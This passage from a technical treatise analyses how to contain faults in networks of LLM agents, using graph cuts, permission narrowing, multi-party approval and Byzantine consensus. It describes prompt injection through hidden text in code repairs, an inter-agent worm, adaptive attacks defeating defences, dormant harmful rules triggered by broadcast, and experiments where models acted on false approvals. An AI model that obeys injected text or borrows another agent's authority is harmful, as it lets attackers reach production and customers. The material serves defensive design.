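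### Finding the smallest and cheapest cuts

Menger's theorem, which Karl Menger proved in 1927, gives a quick way to check that no smaller cut exists. If no edge leads directly from one node to another, the smallest number of nodes that separates them equals the largest number of paths between them that share no intermediate node. The theorem concerns a single destination, so the two sinks need an artificial node T with edges X→T and Y→T. The paths W→P→C→V→D→X→T and W→M→A→Y→T share only their endpoints. Stopping one agent can break only one of them, so a cut needs at least two members. A version for edges counts paths that share no edge.

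Separate paths let a network keep working when an agent fails, but each extra path also adds to the number of agents that the company must stop to contain a fault.

Menger's theorem counts every node equally, but stopping some agents loses more work than stopping others. Suppose the company loses 5 units of work by stopping P, 4 by stopping M, 3 each by stopping A and C, 2 by stopping V and 1 by stopping D. The *max-flow min-cut theorem* can be used to find the cut that loses the least work. If each edge is a pipe with a limited capacity, the largest possible flow from the source to the sink equals the smallest total capacity of any edge cut. No flow can exceed the capacity of any cut, because everything that flows has to cross every cut. An algorithm that Ford and Fulkerson published in 1956 shows that some flow reaches this limit. It adds flow until it can add no more, then identifies a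 cut whose capacity equals that flow.

The theorem puts capacities on edges, but the company's costs are for stopping nodes. *Node splitting* converts these node costs into edge capacities. It replaces each agent or store v with two nodes, v_in and v_out. All edges into v end at v_in, all edges out of v start at v_out, and a new edge v_in→v_out has a capacity equal to the cost of stopping v. The original edges get a capacity too large for the minimum cut to include them. Here 19 is enough, because stopping all six nodes would cost only 18.

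The algorithm can then run on the example as follows.

1. It sends 1 unit along W→P→C→V→D→X, which fills D.
2. It sends 3 units along W→M→A→Y, which fills A. The total flow is now 4.
3. It searches for another route with spare capacity. The search gets through P, M, C and V, but every way onward leads into A or D, and both are full.

The search has stopped at A and D, so {A, D} is a cut, with a capacity of 3 + 1 = 4. No cut can have a smaller capacity, because 4 units flow from W to the sinks. On other graphs, the algorithm may also need to redirect flow that it sent earlier. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the graph, so the method remains practical for networks far too large to check by hand.

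| Node cut | Cost | What W can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| {A, D} | 4 | P, M, C, V |
| {A, V} | 5 | P, M, C |
| {A, C} | 6 | P, M |
| {P, M} | 9 | nothing |

The cheapest cut keeps W's errors away from customers and production but lets them into most of the network. If the company later restarts A and D without cleaning up, a false note in M or a faulty repair waiting at V can continue to the sinks. With {P, M}, there is nothing to clean beyond W, provided that the company made the cut before the fault left W. (Cutting a network in which a fault is already spreading is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

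The company can account for this by assigning a penalty e to each node that W can still affect. It adds an edge of capacity e from each v_out to T and computes the minimum cut as before. The four options now total 4 + 4e, 5 + 3e, 6 + 2e and 9. {A, D} has the lowest total when e is below 1, {A, C} when e is between 1 and 1.5, and {P, M} when e is above 1.5. The optimal cut therefore depends heavily on e, which somebody has to estimate.

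### What the guarantee depends on

A cut supports a strong claim: nothing that W produces can change what happens at X or Y. The proof takes one line, since influence has to travel along a path and every path contains something blocked. It doesn't matter whether the fault is an attack or an honest mistake, or how capable the model is. But the claim has four premises:

- the graph contains every edge that can carry influence
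- the blocking is complete
- the nodes that do the blocking are themselves sound
- the fault starts where the company assumed it would

The cut {P} fails when the first premise is false. The company would have computed and installed a correct cut for the message-only graph, but W could still have reached both sinks.

Different cuts are vulnerable to different omissions from the graph. A missing edge defeats a node cut if it runs from W, or a node W can still affect, to a sink or a node that can still reach one. With {P, M} in place, such an edge could start only at W and end at A, C, V, D, X or Y, so 1 × 6 = 6 possible missing edges would defeat the cut. With {A, D}, there are five possible starts and two possible ends, which gives 5 × 2 = 10. Some omissions are much more likely than others, so these counts don't measure how likely a cut is to fail. For instance, if W's browser can log in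 to a webmail account, the graph needs an edge W→Y, which defeats all four node cuts.

A cut near the sinks can also fail when agents share credentials. In the earlier variant where A and D share the service account K, gates on the tool edges D→X and A→Y would miss the paths that run through K, such as D→K→X. The node cut {A, D} would still work because it stops both agents that can use the account.

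The second premise requires complete mediation, meaning that every use of the channel passes through the gate. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), this covers alternative names for the same tool, command-line access, connectors, background scripts, automatic retries and changes to configuration. Matsuoka adds that limits on an agent's permissions count only if something outside the agent enforces them, as with the split memory M₁ and M₂.

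A cut can also fail because nobody turns it on. Matsuoka cites tests of AgentWorm, an attack that spreads between agents, in which a sandbox (an isolated environment for running the agent) reduced full infections to zero. None of the 82 public configurations of the software that the same researchers examined had the sandbox turned on.

Like a tight hop limit, complete blocking also stops genuine warnings along with false ones. Most companies will therefore want a gate that lets some messages through. The edge has to stay in the graph for whatever passes, so the guarantee covers less. For example, a gate on A→Y could accept only a customer number and a flaw number and insert them into a fixed letter. A compromised W could still cause an unnecessary email, but it could not choose the wording.

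### Checkpoints that can fail

The third premise is easy to overlook because a node cut, strictly speaking, stops the agents in it. In practice, a company may keep one of those agents running as a checkpoint. If that agent is compromised, it no longer blocks anything.

The deployer D is the clearest case because it connects directly to X, so no node cut exists if D is the source. (The algorithm for a related problem in Xiao (2026), *Solving (Vertex-Weighted) Directed Multiway Cut Faster Than 2ⁿ*, stops immediately without a solution if it finds an edge between two nodes that it has to separate by removing others.) While D keeps running, only a gate on the edge D→X helps. The gate must not rely on D's report of what it is installing. It could compare the release with a record of the approved repair that D cannot alter. A is in the same position with respect to Y.

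Suppose the company chooses {A, V}, stops A, and keeps the reviewer V running with instructions to reject anything suspicious. V is a language model, and text hidden in a repair can influence its judgement of that repair. V will tend to refuse bad repairs, but this isn't guaranteed, so the path C→V→D stays in the graph even if V catches almost all of them.

The evidence suggests that such tendencies fail under pressure. In the AgentWorm tests that Matsuoka cites, a warning written in ordinary language reduced the attack's success rate from 0.65 to 0.37. Matsuoka also cites Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences against malicious prompts. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although many had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. That work tested defences for models in general, not a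 code reviewer like V, so the exact figures won't carry over.

Matsuoka proposes that tests record separately whether the agent recognised an attack, whether it refused, whether software outside the agent denied the action, and whether the system recovered without loss. Only the last two still count when the model is compromised. A reviewing model is still useful because it makes harm less likely, and a later section covers those probabilities. V could become a true cut only if its decision stopped depending on a model's reading of the text. An ordinary program that rejects every version number missing from an official list would always block those versions, but it would not stop a harmful repair that used a listed version.

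### Not knowing where the fault starts

The company chose its cuts assuming that W is the source. If the fault starts in the coder C, cutting {P, M} does not stop it from reaching X, because the path C→V→D→X is still open. Cutting {A, D} stops a fault that starts in C, P, M or V.

These are the same four nodes that the table lists as still exposed under {A, D}. If W can still affect a node after the cut, that node cannot have an open path to a sink, because W would then have one too. So the last column of the table also lists other starting points that each cut contains. A cut close to the sinks works against many sources, but it lets the fault spread further inside the network than a cut close to W, which only works against W.

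Gates on A→Y and D→X are the cuts closest to the harmful actions. If those edges are the only ways to reach Y and X, the gates cover a fault that starts in any of the six agents or the memory, including A and D. For a company that doesn't know which agent will fail first, it seems sensible to build these gates first, then add a cut near W to limit the cleanup. But if the two layers share a weakness, the same flaw might disable both.

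### When one action removes many edges

So far, each action has stopped one node or one channel, but real controls often stop several at once. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) studies this problem for ordinary computer networks.

In an *attack graph*, unlike an influence graph, each node is a state of the whole network: which services are running, which machines trust each other and what access the intruder has to each machine. Each edge is a single intrusion step, which requires certain conditions and changes the state. A path from the initial state to the intruder's goal is a complete attack. Jha and colleagues produced these graphs with a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can enter for violations of a given rule. Their graphs contain every attack that the network model allows, and only states and edges that are part of an attack.

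This detail makes the graphs large. The paper's first example has two target machines and four kinds of intrusion step. An expanded version adds two machines, four kinds of step, several vulnerabilities and more flexible firewall settings, and its graph has 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. By contrast, adding two agents to an influence graph adds two nodes.

Many edges of an attack graph represent the same kind of step taken at different moments, so one security measure can remove all of them. In the small example, every successful attack needed the same three of the four kinds of step, so disabling any one of those three was enough to stop the intruder. Disabling the fourth still left attacks possible, but any successful attack would set off an alarm.

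Jha and colleagues found that checking whether a set of measures is sufficient is much easier than finding the smallest sufficient set. To check a set, the defender deletes every edge that the measures remove and tests whether the goal is still reachable, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Finding the smallest sufficient set is *NP-hard*. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every large case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

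They showed this by relating the problem to *minimum hitting set*. Each successful attack uses some combination of steps, and the defender needs the smallest set that includes at least one step from each combination. A small graph can contain an enormous number of combinations, because n independent two-way choices give 2ⁿ of them. Their greedy method repeatedly disables the step that appears in the most remaining combinations. If no step appears in more than d combinations, the resulting set is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times as large as the smallest one. For d = 1,000,000 that factor is about 14, which is a poor guarantee, though it only limits the worst case. The method also needs to count combinations quickly, and the paper shows how to do so only for graphs without cycles in which no attack uses the same step twice.

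Jha and colleagues first look for a small set of steps to disable, then for a small set of measures that disables them. This can miss the smallest set of measures. For example, the method might choose two steps that need separate measures, even though a single measure could disable three other steps and also block the attack.

Later researchers named the general problem *minimum label cut*. Every edge has a label, removing a label removes all its edges, and the aim is to separate a source from a sink by removing as few labels as possible. *Approximating the Weighted Minimum Label s-t Cut Problem* (Zhang, 2020) notes that the problem also describes communication networks in which many links that seem unrelated rely on one physical cable.

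Something similar happens in the example if three services carry all the traffic. A message service carries the five messages between agents, a memory service carries the four edges to and from M, and a tool gateway carries D→X and A→Y. The edge cuts {W→P, W→M} and {D→X, A→Y} both contain two edges, so the ordinary algorithm does not distinguish between them. But the company would have to switch off both the message and memory services to make the first cut, and only the tool gateway to make the second.

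Stopping an agent also removes several edges at once, but that problem is easy because all those edges meet at one node, and node splitting can represent them with a single edge. Revoking a credential is easy for the same reason, if the graph represents the credential as a hub. The message service can't be represented as a hub, because the graph would then contain paths that the routing rules forbid, such as W→service→D.

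According to *A tight quasi-polynomial bound for Global Label Min-Cut* (2022), the problem stays NP-hard even when each label covers at most two edges. In that case, the ordinary minimum edge cut algorithm still gives a good approximation. Suppose the best solution uses k labels and no label covers more than f edges. Those labels remove at most kf edges, so the smallest edge cut has at most kf edges, and those edges carry at most kf labels. With f = 2, the algorithm therefore removes at most twice the optimal number of labels. *Solving the minimum labeling global cut problem by mathematical programming* (2019) reports this bound and a similar one that depends on the length of the longest path.

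The approximation guarantee is weaker when labels cover many edges. The algorithm in Zhang's paper guarantees a result within a constant multiple of n^(2/3) times the optimum, where n is the number of nodes. For a network of 1,000 nodes, n^(2/3) is 100, so the guarantee is too loose to offer much reassurance.

None of this matters much to a company with few switches. Ten services give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a computer can test each with one search of the graph. Thirty services give about a billion, and testing them all starts to become impractical.

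### Keeping several parties apart

A second difficulty arises when there are several sources and sinks, and the company needs to separate only certain pairs of them. Separating every source from every sink is still easy, because one artificial node can stand for all the sources and another for all the sinks.

Suppose the company accepts that web warnings lead to repairs and that findings about customers lead to emails, but wants to stop W from affecting Y and A from affecting X. Blocking A→M stops A from affecting X. Blocking A→Y stops W from affecting Y, but it also stops the legitimate emails. To keep the emails, the company could instead block P→A and M→A, along with A→M, and have staff give A its tasks. That makes three blocked edges. A person can weigh these options in a graph this small, but in a large one, blocking a single edge may help separate several forbidden pairs, so combining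 the minimum cuts for each pair may not give the minimum cut overall.

*Multiway cut* is the version in which no member of a group may influence any other, as when a company hosts agents for rival customers. Xiao notes that in undirected graphs, the problem becomes NP-hard at three members. Modeling agent networks requires directed graphs, where the problem becomes NP-hard at two members because the cut has to block influence both ways.

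With two members, the company can approximate the best two-way cut by computing the minimum cut in each direction and installing both. Neither cut can have a greater weight than the best two-way cut, so their combined weight is at most twice the optimum. Xiao cites a method with the same factor of two for any number of members.

Exact answers take much longer to compute. Xiao's algorithm was the first to run faster than trying every subset of nodes, but its running time still grows as 1.9967ⁿ, compared with 2ⁿ. At 30 nodes that saves about 5%, ignoring other factors in the running time, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Directed Multiway Cut* (2011) is more useful to someone who can stop only a few agents. It shows that the exponential part of the running time can depend only on the size of the cut, although that part grows extremely fast as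 the cut gets larger.

Ranked levels of trust, like those in Biba's model, can also make the smallest cut hard to find. If the company has two levels and wants to stop the lower one from influencing the higher one, an ordinary minimum cut is enough. *Directed Multicut with linearly ordered terminals* (2014) proves that with three levels, such as public web, internal work and production, finding the smallest cut that blocks all upward influence is NP-hard.

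*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes the defender's task as choosing cuts that interrupt every dangerous chain of events while disrupting as little work as possible. This is again a hitting-set problem, but with agents there may be infinitely many chains, so nobody can list them all at design time, and a faster algorithm wouldn't help. As a compromise, the paper uses rules that assign a fixed cut to each class of file or memory. An ordinary minimum cut works from a graph instead of a list of chains, but it only covers chains whose edges someone has included in the graph.

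### Harm that needs several conditions at once

An influence graph treats any single path as sufficient for harm, but some harms require several things to happen together. Modeling these requires ANDs as well as ORs. For example, if D installs a repair only when V has approved it and an automated test has passed, blocking either the approval or the passing test result stops the installation. The same logic applies when several people must sign off, which the next section covers.

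Matsuoka builds one for a hypothetical disaster in which a large number of agents carry the same hidden harmful rule and act on it at about the same time. Six conditions, which Matsuoka calls the core, are always necessary. The rule must be present, remain until it is needed, and be activated by something the agent encounters. The agent must have the authority to act, a valuable target must lie within that authority, and containment and recovery must fail.

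The model also needs a way to affect many agents, and it has three. In the first, a common software release distributes the rule and a later broadcast activates it. In the second, the rule enters agents' lasting memory or settings after release, and again a broadcast activates it. In the third, agents pass it to one another. As a formula:

harm = core AND [(release AND broadcast) OR (seeding AND broadcast) OR copying]

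Blocking any one of the six core conditions prevents the harm. If the company can't do that, it has to close all three routes. The third route depends only on copying, so the company must block copying. The first two routes both need the broadcast, so the company can close them by blocking the broadcast or by blocking both release and seeding. The minimal blocking sets are therefore the six single core conditions, {broadcast, copying} and {release, seeding, copying}. Leaving out any member of the last two sets reopens a route. Scanning new releases alone leaves the second and third routes open.

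The term "minimal cut set" can cause confusion here, because reliability engineers use it for almost the opposite thing. In a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of smaller failures, a minimal cut set is a smallest group of events that together cause the accident. Matsuoka's model has three of these:

- the core with release and broadcast (eight events)
- the core with seeding and broadcast (eight events)
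- the core with copying (seven events)

Matsuoka uses "cut set" only in the blocking sense, which reliability engineers usually call a "path set". Someone who mistook the seven-event group for a list of things to block would install seven controls when one of the six core controls might have been enough.

The two senses are closely related because a blocking set must contain at least one event from every group that causes the accident. In the company's network, the smallest groups of nodes that can carry a fault from W to a sink are {P, A}, {M, A}, {P, C, V, D} and {M, C, V, D}, and the cut {A, D} contains at least one node from each.

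A blocking set that is correct in theory may still be impossible to enforce. Matsuoka argues that a defender can't reliably rule out the first three core conditions, because that would require finding every hidden rule in a model, its memory and its settings, and every event that might activate one. Software can limit authority, protect targets, keep backups out of the agents' reach, and isolate channels to close the routes. These controls prevent different amounts of harm. Protected backups, for example, stop the disaster from becoming permanent or widespread but don't prevent the first deletions.

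The result also depends on the formula being complete. If there were a fourth way to affect many agents, blocking {broadcast, copying} would no longer be enough. A reliable limit on authority would still work, as long as the new route also required the agents to have that authority. Wrongly joining conditions with AND is just as dangerous. If harm could occur without one of the six core conditions, blocking that condition would give no protection, whereas the plain influence graph would still show the path as open.

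Matsuoka found separate experiments and incidents for individual parts of the chain but no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of anyone completing the whole chain. The paper contains no new experiment, but it proposes testing the blocking sets by making one control absolute, such as removing every writable target, and checking whether capable agents can get around it by combining their other tools.

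## Limits on permissions and approval by several parties

Companies more often limit an agent's permissions than cut its channels. They choose which files it can open, which tools it can call and how much harm it may risk. These limits matter, but unlike cutting a channel, they don't limit whom the agent can influence. In the example, the web reader W has almost no permissions, yet a fault in it can still reach everything.

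### Permissions that shrink with each delegation

*Bounded Agents* describes a scheme for limiting permissions when agents delegate work to one another. A session starts when a person gives an agent a task. Authority then passes along a chain p₀, p₁, …, pₙ, where p₀ is the person and each later member is an agent authorized by the one before. Software outside the models keeps a signed record of each agent's *scope*, which has four parts: the resources R it may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X it may not perform in one session.

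When an agent delegates, the software combines its scope with the scope for the new agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent may use only what both scopes allow, and it inherits the prohibitions in both. The planner P therefore can't give the analyst A any access that P lacks.

The scheme also has a harm budget. Each resource r gets a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. The paper's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.78 for sending an external email and 0.88 for a production database. Each agent has a ceiling, β_max, which can't rise along the chain, and a running total, β_consumed, of the budget already used. An agent's *maximal blast radius* contains the resources that are within its scope and that it can still afford:

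BR_max(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_consumed(pᵢ)}

Suppose the company sets a ceiling of 2 for a session in which P delegates to A, and each use of a resource subtracts that resource's score from the agent's allowance. The paper's default multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each delegation, so P gets 1.4 and A gets 0.98. A can send one email, which leaves 0.20, too little for a second. With a starting ceiling of 1, A would get 0.49 and couldn't send an email at all, so the company has to set the ceiling high enough for its longest legitimate chain of delegations.

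The paper's main theorem is that the maximal blast radius never grows down the chain, or BR_max(pᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(pᵢ₋₁) for every i. The proof compares an agent with the one that delegated to it:

1. The new agent's resources are a subset of its parent's, because the software took an intersection.
2. Its ceiling is no higher than its parent's.
3. It inherits its parent's consumed budget and can only add to it, so it has no more budget left than its parent has.
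4. Any resource that it may use and can afford is therefore one that its parent may use and can afford.

Repeating the argument at each delegation covers the whole chain.

The proof would fail without the inherited total in step 3. Suppose P has used 1.3 of its 1.4. If A started from zero, it could send an email that would put P over its ceiling, so P could regain used budget by delegating. The theorem also compares agents only along one chain. If P delegates to A and C at once and each branch keeps its own total, the two could together use 2 × 0.98 = 1.96, which exceeds P's ceiling of 1.4.

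Under narrowing, agents near the top must have every right they pass on, so P can pass on the right to send email only if P has it too. If the deployer D also received its right to install software through P, a compromised P would have direct access to both sinks. The company would do better to give D that right through a chain that doesn't include P.

The list of forbidden combinations is meant to prevent harm that requires two permitted actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending a message outside the company. *Bounded Agents* tested it on InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on agents with tools. None of the 544 data-stealing attacks succeeded with the full list, but 39.9% did when one pair was missing. Of the 510 attacks aimed at direct harm, 60.4% succeeded even with the full list, mostly because a single permitted action was enough. The list would also interfere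 with A's job of reading customer data and sending email. The scheme lets a session declare such a pair as part of its purpose, but the list then doesn't protect against that pair in that session.

A second test simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. Across four simulated workplaces, the limits cut success rates from 75–100% to zero for attacks that sent data or money out, from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered records or bookings. In separate runs, the limits reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points when simulated humans could grant approvals, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. These attacks all used the compromised agent's own tool calls, but an attacker might instead get a different agent to make the call.

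### Borrowing another agent's authority

In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to list everyone's salaries. The employee has no permission to read the salary database, but the agent does, and it answers. The problem exists whenever the list of permissions includes the pair (agent, resource) but not (requester, resource).

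In the example, (W, X) is missing and (D, X) is present. If W's false note leads to a bad repair and V approves it, D installs the repair with a valid permission that the company gave D for this purpose, and nobody exceeds their scope. The table assumes that A's right to send email comes through P and that D's right to install comes directly from the company.

| Agent | Sinks it has permission to use | Sinks it can affect |
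|---|---|---|
| W | none | X, Y |
| P | Y | X, Y |
| A | Y | X, Y |
| C | none | X |
| V | none | X |
| D | X | X |

The two columns match only for D. The theorem in *Bounded Agents* still holds because it concerns what each agent may do with its own authority, but it doesn't limit what W can get D to do.

Narrowing does help against some related attacks. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists a compromised agent with overly broad permissions as a separate threat from the confused deputy, and narrowing reduces that threat. Reid and colleagues describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission creates a new agent that has it. Narrowing blocks this too, because the new agent can't receive permissions its creator lacks. These rules don't limit D, because its permission never came from W.

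A deputy can also lose track of limits that should have applied. In a scenario from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. The payment service can confirm who is calling, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

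An obvious remedy is to attach the limits to the request, so that the finance agent acts only within the permissions shared by everyone whose text shaped the request. This would stop the payment, but in the company's network it would also stop every repair that begins with a web warning, because W has no right to install anything. Biba's low-water mark policy has the same drawback.

A narrower remedy is to check the details of each action. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes giving an agent access to a tool from authorising a particular call with particular values. He examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three restrict which tools or actions an agent can use, but none checks the values in each call against a fixed policy before running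 it. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's default code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's own gate rejected the same call because the account wasn't on an approved list.

For the company, this would mean a gate on D→X with a list of permitted packages and versions. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of such a policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. If staff compiled the list from the notes in M, W could get a bad version onto the list and the gate would let it through. Even a sound list can't catch every harmful repair, so the company may also want somebody to approve each repair.

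### Messages, approvals and actions as separate structures

Approval adds a new kind of relation between agents. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system using three structures. A *communication graph* shows who can deliver messages to whom. An *authorization hypergraph* lists, for each protected action, the groups of signers whose joint approval is enough. A hypergraph edge can join any number of nodes, so one edge can represent a whole group. An *execution graph* shows who can request the action and whether the tool checks the approval first.

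Suppose the company adds a second reviewer, V₂, and a human release manager, H. The tool now installs a repair only if any two of V, V₂ and H have signed it. H can sign but can't request an installation, while D can request one but can't sign. Another agent could carry a signed approval from V to D without being able to sign or request an installation itself.

The *authority cut* of an action x, written κ_A(x), is the size of the smallest group that can authorise it. An attacker must compromise at least this many signers to produce a valid approval for a false claim. The authority cut is 1 with a single signer and 2 under the company's two-of-three rule. It is also 2 when there are two signers and both must sign, although the two rules differ in other ways.

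| Rule | Compromised signers needed for a false approval | Refusals that block a genuine one | Chance of a false approval if each signer fails independently 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signer | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Both of two | 2 | 1 | 1% |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 | 2.8% |

If approval requires any k of n signers, a false approval requires k compromised signers, while n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block a genuine one. Refusals matter because a compromised V can harm X by blocking good repairs. The two-of-three rule prevents V from doing this alone, but it gives an attacker three pairs of signers to choose from instead of one.

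Zhu and colleagues state the conditions under which the authority cut is valid. Each signer must control its own credential, and nobody may forge or share one. If V and V₂ used one service account, they would count as a single signer, and whoever controlled the account could approve anything. Honest signers must not sign false claims that lack support. The software that verifies approvals must be sound and must confirm that each signature is recent and refers to this exact action. Mediation must also be complete, meaning that no action can bypass the approval check.

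### Experiments on routes, signatures and gates

Zhu and colleagues tested these distinctions on invented tasks, such as deciding whether to pay a $100 expense claim. Each task came in two versions that looked identical to the agent, but the claim was true in one and false in the other. The experiments therefore measured how readily the agent relied on what it read. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick, though not every experiment used all four.

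The researchers first varied the route a message took while keeping its final wording fixed, using 120 tasks and 12,480 model calls. They had decided in advance to count a difference as large if it was at least 10 percentage points and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. None of the 27 comparisons met that standard. For 26 of them, the whole interval lay within 10 points of zero, which suggests that the route has little effect when the text doesn't change. The researchers caution that they did not design the experiment to prove the routes were equivalent.

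They then let the agents along the route rewrite the message. Ten of 27 comparisons showed large differences, though none recurred in three or more models. In the approval setting that the paper plots, moving from route A to route D lowered the rate of actions carried out on false claims by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude. The rate didn't change for Nemotron and rose by 6.7 points for Llama. The routes differed in several ways besides length, so the experiment can't show whether longer routes are safer. It does suggest that the company should consider which agents rewrite W's warnings as well as how many agents the warnings pass through.

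Signing a message changed how much the models trusted it but did not help them tell true claims from false ones. In one experiment, Claude chose the protected action 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points more often on false claims when the message carried authenticated, delegated authority. The increase was similar for true claims, and Nemotron showed the same pattern. In another experiment, the message carried a verified identity but no authority to approve. Nemotron went from acting on 50% of false claims to acting on none, but it also stopped acting on true claims. Claude never acted and Llama almost always did, with or without the verified identity.

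The clearest results concern the gate, an ordinary program designed to reject every invalid approval. In 48 tasks, the researchers gave the models invalid approvals, such as ones with too few signers, and recorded what each model requested and what the tool did. On false claims, GPT-5.4 requested the protected action in 0.8% of trials, Claude in none, Nemotron in 52.1% and Llama in 54.2%. As expected, the tool carried out none of these requests. Without the gate, Nemotron and Llama would have acted on more than half of the false claims.

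After each of the 257 rejections, the researchers showed the model the true state, and it chose a safe next step every time. Models were less reliable at noticing bad approvals before making a request. Of ten kinds of defect, only the reuse of an old approval greatly reduced requests in three models. A model can read a date but can't verify a cryptographic signature from its text.

The authority cut predicts when a valid approval for a false claim becomes possible, but not whether a model will request the action. Nemotron requested it in 40–50% of false cases even when no signer was compromised. Claude was so cautious under the two-of-three rule that it used only 0.8% of valid approvals for true claims, so the extra safety came with the loss of nearly all the useful work.

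An experiment using only Llama tested what happens once enough signers are compromised. Below the authority cut, the tool never acted on a false claim. At the cut, it acted every time, because the approval was valid and the gate could not check the facts independently. The researchers chose Llama because it behaved as expected in a pilot, so the result confirms how the mechanism works but doesn't show how models in general would behave. A test of routes, approvals and gates together failed its quality checks, and the researchers left it out of their findings.

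In the company's network, an attacker might get a false approval without compromising two signers separately. V and V₂ both read the repair that C wrote. If text hidden in the repair persuades both of them, they sign in good faith, and the approval is valid even though no attacker obtained their credentials. The authority cut is still 2, but a fault in C alone is enough. Their signatures violate the condition that honest signers don't sign unsupported false claims.

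### Redundant paths

Approval by several parties is a form of redundancy, which is the counterpart of a cut. A defender must block every path to stop false information, but getting true information through requires enough paths that faulty nodes can't corrupt. Decades before language models existed, computer scientists worked out how many of these paths are needed.

Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, studied networks in which all the reliable nodes must agree on a message even though up to f nodes are faulty. A faulty node can do anything, including sending different messages to different neighbours. He proved that agreement is possible exactly when two conditions hold:

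- the network has at least 3f + 1 nodes
- its connectivity, the smallest number of nodes whose removal splits it, is at least 2f + 1

A network of three nodes shows why f must be less than a third of the total. One node sends a message to two receivers, which then tell each other what they received. If their reports differ, a receiver cannot tell whether the sender sent them different messages or the other receiver is lying, however many more messages the two receivers exchange.

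Dolev's *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (1981) sets out the method of sending messages that gives rise to the connectivity condition. By Menger's theorem, a network with connectivity 2f + 1 has 2f + 1 paths between any two nodes that share no intermediate nodes. The sender sends a copy of its message along each path. The f faulty nodes can corrupt at most f copies, so at least f + 1 arrive intact, and the receiver accepts any value that arrives on f + 1 paths. With only 2f paths, f false copies could tie with f true ones.

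In the example, W's warnings can reach C by two such paths, W→P→C and W→M→C. If P reports that version 4.3 is safe and the note in M gives 4.2, C can detect the conflict but cannot determine which version is correct. With a third relay, Q, C could accept the version that at least two of the three relays report, which would match W's warning even if one relay were faulty.

With Q, the company would also have to stop a third node to cut off W near its source. Redundancy protects W's message from faulty relays, but if W itself is wrong, three paths deliver its mistake more reliably than two did. When the sender is faulty, Dolev's result guarantees only that the reliable receivers all settle on the same value, which may be false.

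### Filtering with only local knowledge

Dolev's method needs either routes planned in advance or messages that list the nodes they passed through. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013), studied a simpler rule for nodes that only have information about their own neighbours. Each node holds a number, and the goal is for all the nodes to converge on the same one. In every round, a node collects its neighbours' numbers and discards up to F of the highest ones above its own and up to F of the lowest ones below it. It then replaces its number with a weighted average of that number and the ones it kept. F is the number of faulty neighbours each node is meant to tolerate.

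High connectivity doesn't guarantee agreement under this rule. LeBlanc and colleagues give a network of eight nodes in two groups of four. Each node is linked to every other node in its group and to two nodes in the other group. The connectivity is 5, so the network meets both of Dolev's conditions for f = 2, which require at least seven nodes and a connectivity of at least 5. If one group starts at 3, the other starts at 8, and every node filters with F = 2, each node discards as extreme the two values it receives from the other group. The groups stay at 3 and 8 forever, even though no node is faulty.

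The rule works only if some node receives values from more outsiders than it can discard. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network *r-robust* if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that group. If no node has more than F faulty neighbours, and each faulty node sends the same value to all its neighbours, then (2F + 1)-robustness guarantees that the reliable nodes converge. Robustness of 2F isn't always enough. An r-robust network also has a connectivity of at least r, but a network with a connectivity of r isn't always r-robust. The eight-node network has a connectivity of 5 and isn't even 3-robust.

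*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes the stronger condition as the trade-off for a method that takes little computation to run. Verifying that a network meets the condition can take far more, however. LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient test for an arbitrary network, and checking every pair of groups means 3,025 pairs for eight nodes and about 100 trillion for thirty. They suggest building robust networks from the start, by taking a small robust core and linking each new node to enough existing ones.

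Agents that compare opinions and ignore outliers might deadlock in the same way. If two teams of agents rate how serious a flaw is from 0 to 10, and each agent discards the two most distant ratings on either side of its own, each team could keep its own rating however long they talk. When the ratings do converge, the rule guarantees only that the result lies between the lowest and highest of the reliable agents' initial ratings. If those agents had all read the same false warning, that range might not include the right answer.

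### Relays that rewrite and signers that think alike

Dolev's proof assumes that a reliable relay passes on a message without altering it. P doesn't meet that assumption, since its job is to turn W's warnings into instructions. By Dolev's definition, an honest agent that summarises what it reads is faulty. If all three relays between W and C rewrote the warning, the design would have three faulty nodes when it can tolerate only one. C might also receive three differently worded accounts, with no exact matches to count. A model could judge whether the accounts agree, but it could be wrong.

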